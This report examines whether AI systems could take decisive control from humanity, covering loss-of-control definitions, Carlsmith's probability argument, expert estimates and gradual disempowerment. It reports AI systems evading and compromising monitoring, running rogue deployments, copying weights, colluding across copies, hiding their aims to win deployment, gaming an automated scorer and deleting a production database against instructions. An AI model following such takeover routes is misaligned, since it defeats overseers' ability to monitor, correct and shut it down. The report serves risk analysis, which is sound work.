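# Could AI Dethrone Humans? The Capabilities, Ownership and Deployment It Would Require

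## What losing control to AI would mean, and what it depends on

Humans now settle the large questions about their own future, such as who governs, what the economy produces and whether to go to war. Some researchers think that artificial intelligence (AI) could end this. In this report, dethronement means that AI systems hold decisive control over human affairs and humans cannot realistically take it back. Decisive control is the power to settle these large questions against the will of everyone else. A trading program that crashes a stock market for an afternoon does harm, but it does not have that power. Leaving a government's tax decisions to software is not dethronement either, if the government could return them to civil servants the next year.

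AI could dethrone humans through a takeover, in which AI systems act to gain control against human wishes. It could also do so through gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without anyone seizing power.

A developer trains an AI model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute (chips, data centres and electricity) can run the model. Weights can be transferred as a file, so they are much easier to copy than a data centre, which needs a building site and a power supply. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little human direction. Alignment is the work of getting systems to behave as their developers and users intend, and a misaligned system is inclined to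 act in ways that conflict with those intentions.

### Power over people and power to live well

What people would lose depends on what power means. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes power over others from power to achieve one's own ends. A party has power over others to the extent that it can get them to do things they would not otherwise do. The second kind of power is the capacity to take a broad range of actions, and Bales cares most about the actions that make up a flourishing life.

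A nurse might live in a city where AI systems control the hospital, the bank and her block of flats. They set her shifts and rent, and neither she nor anyone she votes for has a say over them. She may still be well paid, see her friends and raise her children as she likes, so she can lose all power over the institutions around her and still have the power to live a good life. Bales similarly notes that an AI system could direct human labour simply by paying for it, which need not curtail people's daily lives and might improve them.

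Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. Domination is illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach who decides on training and positions with the team's consent has power over the players but does not disempower them, because that power is legitimate. Incapacitation is the loss of the means to build a decent life, such as food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss, as a species, of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Dethronement is closest to disenfranchisement, but the two differ. Bales imagines humans keeping most of Earth's resources while AI systems run the rest of the galaxy. He considers those humans largely disenfranchised, though he admits that some would deny they had lost any power. By the definition above, they have not been dethroned, because they still run their own affairs.

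The distinction also reveals a gap in the common argument that humans will lose power because AI systems will gain it and one party's gain is another's loss. The last premise holds for domination, where somebody has to be dominated, but not for "power to". A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth, and the patients gain health. Yet the usual reason for expecting AI systems to pursue power is that money and technology help with almost any goal, which is a reason to pursue "power to". The argument therefore needs a further reason to think that AI systems' gain would be humans' loss.

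Bales identifies two ways AI systems might disempower humans. First, they might take power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. This requires what he calls a Goldilocks zone, in which the systems are strong enough to coerce humans but still weak enough to need human work or fear human resistance. It is also more plausible if force would serve the systems better than trade, and nations often do better by trading than by going to war. Second, systems might leave too little for people if their goals stretch over long periods and large scales and are always better served by more resources. This doesn't require a Goldilocks zone, because the systems need not care what humans do. But it does require goals of this very particular kind, and Bales regards the arguments for expecting them as speculative. He concludes that the matter is unsettled. He also sets aside most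 of what might happen when many systems interact, which he says would need its own paper. That leaves a real gap now that developers deploy agents in large numbers.

### Who would be in charge instead

*New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (2026), an Associated Press story that ABC News carried in September, sorts doomsday scenarios into two groups: those in which a superintelligent system controls people, and those in which a rogue state or a criminal uses AI against everyone else. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, prompted the story by warning that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies put more time into safeguards.

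Before turning to takeover, Bales mentions a case that fits neither group, in which people deploy AI in so many places that the world becomes too complex for them to understand or shape. It is best treated as a separate, third outcome.

Losing control to AI could mean that AI systems rule, that a few humans rule through AI, or that nobody is in charge. If a few humans rule, most people lose their say but humans as a species do not, so this is not strictly dethronement. If nobody is in charge, decisions are spread across many systems, none of which follows an overall plan. This counts as dethronement once AI systems collectively make the decisions that matter and people can no longer take those decisions back. Which remedies would work depends on the outcome. A kill switch held by a company's chief executive offers some protection against a rogue system, but none if the chief executive is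 using AI to seize power.

### What counts as loss of control

Most policy documents use the term "loss of control" rather than "dethronement", and their definitions differ. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which came out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, distinguishes between active and passive kinds. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by disabling the software that monitors them. Passive loss of control can occur without any resistance from AI systems, when people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight.

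In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define loss of control as a situation in which nobody controls a general-purpose AI any longer, and regaining control would be impossible or come at a huge cost. Their chapter on the subject deals only with active loss of control, so its judgements don't cover every way of losing control.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has tried to put the concept on a scale. For Apollo, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) placed scenarios by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They arrived at three degrees:

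- **Deviation** does some harm or causes inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. One example of an AI system escaping its user's direction is the coding system that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing.
- **Bounded loss of control** does great damage and is difficult to contain, though still possible, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, as when humanity dies out.

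The scale is based on limited evidence. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate an economic cost, and four of those ended in human extinction. They set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion, based on a threshold the United States government once used for cyberattacks of national importance. They used the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so the chart cannot distinguish a brief disaster from a mild but lasting one.

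More important for dethronement, the scheme excludes gradual disempowerment as too uncertain for the method. The method would have trouble measuring it anyway, because a society in which people live comfortably but decide nothing might show no economic loss.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, draws the boundary elsewhere, first asking whether recovery would be extremely costly or impossible. He then divides the recoverable cases into adversarial ones, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, and accidental ones, which arise from the way people have arranged things. The accidental cases include gradual disempowerment, in which people depend on AI for so long that they lose the skills to do without it, or cannot agree to switch it off. He adds that permanent loss of control need not mean extinction, because humanity might survive at the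 margins. Apollo's scale has no obvious place for that outcome.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting from what humans can no longer do, whereas all the definitions above start from what AI systems do. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, a farmer who manages a farm perfectly and brings in a fine harvest, but cannot cook, still lacks control over feeding himself.

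On their account, an entity (a person, a firm or humanity) is in control only if it meets four conditions. It must be able to set and change its goals. It must have a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding and intervening. It must have enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way. And the parts of the system it relies on must have goals that fit its own.

Humans can therefore lose control without any AI system gaining it. If interactions among many AI purchasing agents wrecked the food supply, people would have lost control of something they care about a great deal, but no machine would be ruling them. Control also depends on who is meant and at what level. A ministry may lose control of one programme but still control policy, and one group may control a situation in which another has lost control. The proposed definition is broad. Chin and colleagues themselves say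 that loss of control in their sense has been possible for a long time and doesn't require anything close to superintelligence. Dethronement is a narrower case, in which humanity can no longer set or change its highest goals and AI systems hold that power instead.

### Capability, propensity, deployment and ownership

Bengio and colleagues hold that active loss of control requires three things together. The first is capability, meaning what a system can do when it is well resourced and well directed. The relevant abilities include evading oversight and acting on long plans. The second is propensity, meaning what the system tends to do in actual use. It must be inclined to turn those abilities against human control, because it is misaligned or because somebody built or instructed it to. The third is the deployment environment, meaning the use people put the system to and its technical and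 institutional setting. That setting includes the system's access, which is the means it has to affect the world, such as an internet connection, and its permissions, which are the actions it has authority to take with those means, such as making payments.

Each factor can be present without the others. A very capable system is still a tool if it has no inclination to undermine anyone, and a misaligned system with little ability is only a nuisance. A system that is both able and inclined to escape has few opportunities to do so if it only answers customers' questions about parcels, but one that administers cloud servers could set up computing resources for itself or copy its weights elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement among experts to these three factors. Some experts expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour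 in time, while others think human extinction is plausible.

The structure fits a takeover better than it fits gradual disempowerment. In gradual disempowerment, people hand over decisions because the machines are cheaper or faster, which can happen even if no system has a harmful propensity. So an expert who became convinced that alignment was solved would have good reason to worry less about a takeover, but no comparable reason to worry less about gradual disempowerment.

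Ownership must also be on the list, because the main views disagree about its effects. Companies, governments and individuals own the weights and the compute, and they decide where a system runs and what it may access. On one view, this keeps humans in charge. On another, it does, but the owners will rule everyone else. On a third, legal ownership gives little control over a system that its owner cannot understand or switch off.

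Legal personhood is the standing to own property, make contracts and sue in one's own name. An AI system that employs the nurse in the earlier example needs either that standing or people willing to hold the money for it. Ownership alone does not settle the matter, because it determines who makes the choice but not what they choose. Bengio and colleagues point out that competition may push those who deploy AI to spend less on safeguards when safeguards are slow or expensive.

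### Possible, likely, inevitable

The idea of losing control to machines is older than the computer. In June 1863 the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler under the name Cellarius. Butler argued that people were breeding their own successors and would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. He thought they would probably be better off, fed and kindly treated by machines that still needed them for repairs and reproduction. He considered this outcome only a matter of time, and called for war to the death on every machine. Alan Turing, the British mathematician, predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. Gruetzemacher notes that Turing cited Butler's novel *Erewhon* in connection with this prediction, although the machines in the novel never take control.

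Norbert Wiener, the American founder of cybernetics, turned the idea into an engineering problem. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) was more worried about the objectives people give machines than about machines pursuing their own, although the Associated Press credits him with warning about the latter. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, a draughts program could already beat the man who wrote it. A machine that outpaces its makers may finish before they understand what it is doing, so they had better be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. Wiener's example is a bottle factory that is set to maximise output and bankrupts its owner by making bottles that can't be sold.

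Five years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good described a machine that far surpasses humans in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that it would be the last invention humans need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The novelist Vernor Vinge quoted this passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and objected that such a machine would no more be a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits.

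These writers made claims of different strength. Wiener's is about what could happen. One convincing account of a coherent way to meet every condition is enough to show that dethronement is possible. The fact that dethronement has never happened does not refute such an account.

Good also thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century, which did not happen. A claim about likelihood needs an estimate for each condition, given the ones before it. Suppose, for illustration, that someone puts the necessary capability at 80 per cent, a harmful propensity at 50 per cent given that capability, and a deployment that lets the system succeed at 50 per cent given both. Takeover by that route has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20 per cent. The figure excludes gradual disempowerment, which does not require a harmful propensity and needs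 its own estimate. The chance of dethronement by either route is at least as high as the larger of the two estimates. Bales says that not all the conditions on his own list have to hold for humans to lose power radically, and that even if all of them held, the result would not be certain.

It is much harder to show that losing control to AI is inevitable, because that means showing that no choice open to people would prevent it. Owners would not hold systems back, governments could not make them do so, alignment would fail, and nobody could cut the power in time. Butler's letter instead describes a trend and adds one argument. He writes that if his readers reply that destroying every machine is impossible, this only proves that their servitude has already begun. But people's refusal to give up their steam engines doesn't show that they are unable to.

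## The view that AI systems could seize control

Some researchers think that AI systems more capable than humans would take power if they had the wrong goals, and that people could no longer stop them. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, laid out this argument in steps and gave each a probability. He contrasts such systems with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas an AI system that needed power to reach its goals would work against the people containing it, and might plan better than they do.

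### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and can predict what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. He estimated the probability of each premise by 2070, assuming all earlier premises were true. The table also shows whether each premise mainly concerns capability, propensity or deployment, and the product of the probabilities up to that point.

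| Premise | Factor | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | Capability | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | Deployment | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | Propensity | 40% | 21% |
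| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | Propensity and deployment | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | Capability and deployment | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe | None (a value judgement) | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for his six premises (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95) gives 0.051, or about a 5 per cent chance of existential catastrophe, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Humans have already lost control by the end of the fifth premise, so his figure for dethronement by this route is the product of the first five probabilities, 5.4 per cent.

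Carlsmith's main doubt about the incentives is that companies might get the same work out of collections of narrow systems, none of which plans or understands power. His third premise concerns alignment. Developers select models that score well on tests, without directly controlling or understanding what the models aim for, so he expects a fully safe APS system to be very hard to build. He puts the premise's probability no higher than 40 per cent because a system needs to behave well only in the situations it meets, and training hard against visible power-seeking might achieve that. A dangerous system also has to look good enough to deploy. It could do so by hiding its aims, but only if it cared about being deployed and nobody caught it. Developers might also knowingly deploy a dangerous system because it was very profitable or a rival was about to release one.

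Carlsmith thinks that if dangerous systems are tempting to use, somebody careless will probably use one. But he also expects smaller failures to come first and serve as warnings, and everyone involved has strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar disaster. Even a disaster that large would fall far short of a takeover. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and governments stayed in charge through Covid-19, which cost the United States $16 trillion by an estimate Carlsmith cites.

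By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his total to more than 10 per cent. He didn't revise his estimate for each premise, but a reader who now regards the first two as certain and keeps his other estimates comes close to the new total, with 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or just under 10 per cent. That reader is still uncertain about how hard alignment is, how carefully people deploy these systems and whether they can correct a failure in time.

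### Winning by numbers or by intelligence

Carlsmith's fifth premise needs an explanation of how AI systems could defeat everyone else. They might do so because there would be an enormous number of them. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, imagines AI systems with roughly human abilities that can do anything a person could do remotely from a computer. He assumes for the sake of argument that they want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate to do it.

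His argument relies on training a model being far more expensive than running it. When training ends, the developer still has the computers, and can use them to run copies:

*copies running for a year = compute used in training ÷ compute needed to run one copy for a year*

Using cost estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky estimated that several hundred million copies of an AI system could be run. That is equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the number of active and reserve members of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it, so there might soon be billions.

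Karnofsky doubts that people could stop the AI systems by cutting the power, because he expects the systems to mostly behave until they have somewhere safe to run, much as rebels avoid attacking a government until they can win together. The AI systems might pay or threaten people to rent servers for them, or fake a company's records so that its data centre appeared to be doing the company's work. He also doubts that having rival companies own different systems would help if the systems sided with one another against humans.

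The number of copies depends heavily on how much compute each one needs. If each needs ten times as much as Karnofsky assumed, there would be tens of millions of copies instead of hundreds of millions, which is still more than any army. Whether the copies would cooperate matters much more. Copies of one model share the same weights, but they work for different owners under different instructions, and Karnofsky assumes they would cooperate without arguing for it. There is now some evidence that such cooperation can happen. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately joined in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

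Large numbers of AI systems could also make a takeover hard to reverse. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers. By then people would have no other workforce, and the AI workers could stop any attempt to take the work back.

An older argument relies on AI systems being far more intelligent than humans. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a system with "cognitive superpowers". In Karnofsky's summary, such a system could design a better version of itself, hack software across the world, manipulate people, get rich and invent weapons that overpower armies. It would also plan well enough not to attempt a takeover that humans could detect and stop. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Bostrom's argument that human extinction could easily follow,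 because humans are made of useful materials and depend on many more.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers grow AI models through training instead of designing them, so nobody can choose what a superintelligence built this way will want. They think its goals would almost certainly be incompatible with human survival. They predict that humans would lose but don't claim to know how, just as a beginner playing a chess champion can predict the result but not the moves.

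Strict limits on compute would weaken Karnofsky's argument, which relies on there being many copies of AI systems. They might matter less to Bostrom's argument and Yudkowsky and Soares's, because a single system that was far enough ahead might not need many copies. If extra intelligence turned out to help less than expected, because experiments and factories take time however clever the planner is, that would weaken these two arguments much more than Karnofsky's.

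People often support the argument from intelligence by pointing to chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but weak. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. Chimpanzees also could not shape how humans evolved, whereas humans can shape the AI systems they build.

### A route through an AI company

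In August 2026 Cotra described a more specific route. She had just helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack with METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. Her route starts with a rogue deployment, meaning AI agents running on real computers without their developer's knowledge or permission. It has four steps:

1. Agents inside an AI company set up a lasting rogue deployment and compromise the security and monitoring that would expose it.
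2. The company keeps training more capable models. The agents draw these into their group and try to make them serve the group's interests.
3. The company hands more and more work to AI, until the group controls the company's operations and the development of later models.
4. Governments and militaries come to depend on the same systems, which lets the group seize power by force.

Cotra thought that the most advanced agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. She gave no date for the later steps and said only that it seemed plausible they would follow, though some readers took her to be forecasting a takeover in six months. She treated ability and inclination separately. The agents in July were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people over a long period. She thought another jump of that size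 in cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could make agents try very hard to keep a rogue deployment going.

The second step may be the most difficult. If humans can't reliably give a new model the goals they want, rogue agents face the same problem, and a new model might expose them to the company. But the agents might be doing much of the training work themselves, and models that one company trains in similar ways could share tendencies without anyone arranging it. The route also takes time, giving people chances to find the group and shut it down. Cotra worries that future groups would hide better than the agents in July did, so people might not get another clear warning.

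*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a similar course of events. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts advances in AI. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez summarised the scenario as a rapid path to superintelligence, made more dangerous by a race between the United States and China, that could end in a takeover by misaligned AI. In the worse of its two endings, a misaligned model builds a successor to serve the first model's aims, and American officials give that successor more and more responsibility because they fear falling behind China.

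The two scenarios differ mainly in what people know. Cotra's agents succeed by staying hidden, while in *AI 2027* the company finds evidence that its model is misaligned and keeps using it. Better monitoring could stop Cotra's scenario at the first step, but it would stop the one in *AI 2027* only if the people in charge were willing to act on what they found and lose ground to a rival.

### Christiano's warning

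In September 2026, Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). He helped invent the technique of training AI models on human feedback, led alignment work at OpenAI and later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. He has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he says he speaks as a private citizen.

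Opening the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and even Donald Trump would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. This is very close to dethronement as defined here. Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as possible, and he hopes governments will lower it by slowing development. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer after whom the lectures are named, gave a similar warning at the event, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026).

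A week later, in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said that the risk of takeover in the next year alone was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and well above 10 per cent if developers pressed ahead without precautions. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down.

These figures are consistent with each other. If the risk were the same each year, a 50 per cent chance over three years would mean about 21 per cent a year, since 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79 is roughly a half. The figures also imply pessimism about alignment. If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, and the chance of superintelligence is one in three, a total risk above 10 per cent means that superintelligence would lead to a takeover more than 30 per cent of the time. Carlsmith's 2021 numbers for the third, fourth and fifth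 premises multiply to only about 10 per cent.

Christiano's scenario, which Häggström (2026) summarises in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, starts where Cotra's does. A rogue group of agents gains control of its own company and copies itself outside the company. Billions of copies then take control of the infrastructure that runs on the internet and overthrow the US government. Cotra's agents wait for governments to depend on them, whereas Christiano's rely on numbers like those Karnofsky described.

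Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that the board member wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. He argues that if a company slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its models or methods and race ahead. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that fixing this could take six to twelve months. He admitted that few people share his view.

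He changed his mind partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. This is strong evidence that capability is growing fast. It is much weaker evidence that the systems would try to take over or that people would give them the opportunity, and a 10 per cent risk within a year depends on all three.

### Whether multiplying premises misleads

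Multiplying is the right way to combine conditional probabilities, but people make mistakes when they choose the numbers. Yudkowsky calls one such mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so dividing an event into more steps lowers their estimate of its overall probability. Ten steps at 80 per cent each give only 11 per cent, even when the event is almost certain.

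Ignoring the links between premises can make the total too low as well. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is hard, and that Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises each have a probability of 80 per cent if it is hard and 10 per cent if it is easy. Someone who considers each premise separately would give each 45 per cent and multiply them to get about 9 per cent. The correct answer is about 26 per cent, because the premises tend to be true together. Carlsmith used conditional probabilities to avoid this error, but he concedes that it is difficult to imagine fully what one would believe if the earlier premises had come true.

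A link between premises can also make the total too high. A trillion-dollar disaster would frighten governments, which might shut down the systems responsible. If that reaction cut the probability of the fifth premise from 40 to 10 per cent, Carlsmith's total would fall from 5.1 to 1.3 per cent. He had already allowed for some such reaction. He also doubts his argument on the general ground that detailed pictures of the future usually turn out to be wrong.

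*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a more basic objection to Carlsmith's framing, which lists what has to go wrong and, the reviewer thinks, pushes estimates of the risk down. Soares has raised a similar concern. One could instead list what has to go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. If that required four successes, each with a probability of 80 per cent, the chance of all four would be 41 per cent, leaving a risk of 59 per cent. Carlsmith tried to guard against this effect by restating his argument with fewer premises and in terms of things going well, and by keeping his numbers consistent across the versions. He points out that a short list can hide how many things have to happen.

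One critic of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the version Carlsmith posted for discussion, noted that a 5 per cent risk means 95 per cent confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070. Carlsmith treats the 5 per cent, which is a product of several probabilities, as a lower bound. He would add a percentage point or two for cases it leaves out, such as somebody building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, or a system that falls short of his APS definition seeking power.

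The 2021 figure was probably too low because it leaves out some routes and three of its premises depend on the same unknown, the difficulty of alignment. But this doesn't justify a figure close to certainty. To reach 95 per cent, the six premises would have to average more than 99 per cent each. Yudkowsky reaches an estimate above 95 per cent by rejecting the argument's structure. He expects disaster unless people first solve several very hard problems.

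### What experts and forecasters estimate

In the best-known survey, from 2023, AI researchers were asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. A minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean. The question has no deadline and covers misuse and gradual disempowerment as well as takeover, so a researcher's figure for takeover alone should be lower.

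Small changes to a survey question can affect the answers. In the same year, respondents from leading AI conferences were told to assume that AI could already outperform humans at every task. On that assumption, 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

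Professional forecasters have been much less worried. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions, put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. The median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. Extinction is a narrower outcome than takeover, and these forecasts predate most of the recent progress in AI.

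Newer figures are mostly higher, but they come from less representative groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean of 50.5 per cent from an audience at Harvard University that answered a version of the 2023 question. People who attend an event on AI risk are more likely to be worried already, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question. In September 2026 an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10 per cent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gives the period as ten years. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems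 despite safety risk*.

| Who | When | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | About 5% |
| Carlsmith | 2022 | The same | More than 10% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
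| Harvard audience | 2026 | Nearly the same, with "unimpeded" added | Mean 50.5% |
| Anthropic safety researcher | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | More than 10% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Takeover within one year | About 10% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Takeover within three years at full speed | About 50% |

Other recent studies address AI risk but do not estimate the chance of takeover. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks, and they gave 18 of them more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, and that loss is a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers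 in a new survey want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could hold that policy view because of a small risk of a terrible outcome.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the 2023 question. The models learned from human writing, including writing about AI risk, so their answers are of little use as independent evidence.

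Lists of individual estimates are even harder to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a range from below 0.01 per cent for Yann LeCun, another neural network pioneer, to 99.9 per cent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that people define "doom" differently. It lists Hinton at 10 to 20 per cent, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, published a month later, lists him at 50 per cent. Christiano is listed at 46 per cent, but that was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future, by any route, within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of AI takeover at 22 per cent at the time.

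Some figures also depend on the speed of development. In a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a full-speed takeoff, the rapid climb to superintelligence, carries a 75 per cent chance of permanently losing control. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) converts this into monthly hazards, each the chance of catastrophe in that month if it has not happened yet. When the monthly hazards add up to *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so 75 per cent corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39. Halving *H* would still leave a 50 per cent chance. In the paper's model, part of the danger comes from training a stronger AI system whose properties nobody yet knows. That part depends on how far capability advances, not how quickly, so slowing down reduces it only if researchers use the extra time to make the next system safer.

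## The view that humans could give up control without a seizure

Some researchers expect people to lose control through gradual disempowerment, as companies, governments and individuals hand over their decisions to AI one at a time. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues made the fullest case for this in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. By October 2026 the idea had reached mainstream news, in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

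Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, cultures and states have stayed roughly in line with human interests because they could not run without humans. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can withhold their labour, money or obedience, so those in charge have to keep them reasonably content. If AI supplies the same things more cheaply, they argue, institutions will no longer need people and will lose much of the pressure to serve them.

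Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this. They propose some ways to slow the process, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

### The economy, culture and the state

People have influence in the economy because they can refuse to work and because firms compete for the money they spend. If AI does most jobs for less, a strike stops very little, and firms may earn more by selling to each other than to households. Managers also have reason to let AI systems decide what to build and whom to hire, because those who refuse will have higher costs than rivals who agree, and may lose business to them. People might keep some influence by owning shares, though researchers disagree about how much that would protect them.

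Culture consists of the ideas, stories and habits that people copy from one another. Harmful ideas have always spread, but ways of life that ruined their followers tended to die out. AI systems now write stories, recommend videos and keep people company. As they do more of this, an idea could spread because it holds attention or because AI systems repeat it, even if it makes people's lives worse.

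The state depends on people's work for taxes, on officials to carry out its policies, and on soldiers or police to enforce them. A president who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse. A state funded by taxes from AI companies, with automated offices and security forces, would have less reason to worry about its citizens. It could still hold elections, and it might run very efficiently.

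People could try to use one of these systems to protect another. For example, voters could elect a government that taxed automation or reserved certain jobs for humans. But companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of those profits on lobbying and advertising for looser rules. If they succeeded, they would have even more to spend, while workers with lower wages would have less money for unions, campaigns and newspapers. A government that came to rely on revenue from AI companies would also hesitate to restrict them.

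Governments might lose the ability to push back as well as the will. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) suggests that a series of attention-grabbing crises would use up the money and experts needed for long-term planning. The supporting simulation assumes these links, so it is weak evidence that they exist.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

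Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, humans' share of influence shrinks, but they may still live well and even grow richer. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure what they need or shape their own lives. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm.

Suppose households receive 60 per cent of an economy's income, and the economy then grows tenfold while their share falls to 10 per cent. Their total income would rise by two-thirds, from 60 to 100 per cent of the original economy's income. Most people would feel better off and few would have an obvious reason to protest, even though households would now control only 10 per cent of spending.

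Relative disempowerment is enough for dethronement if AI systems make the large decisions and people cannot take back the power to make them. It could also lead to absolute disempowerment. Farms, power stations and data centres compete for land, water and electricity, and whoever controls most of the income can outbid everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction, because a flourishing human population needs a substantial share of the world's resources.

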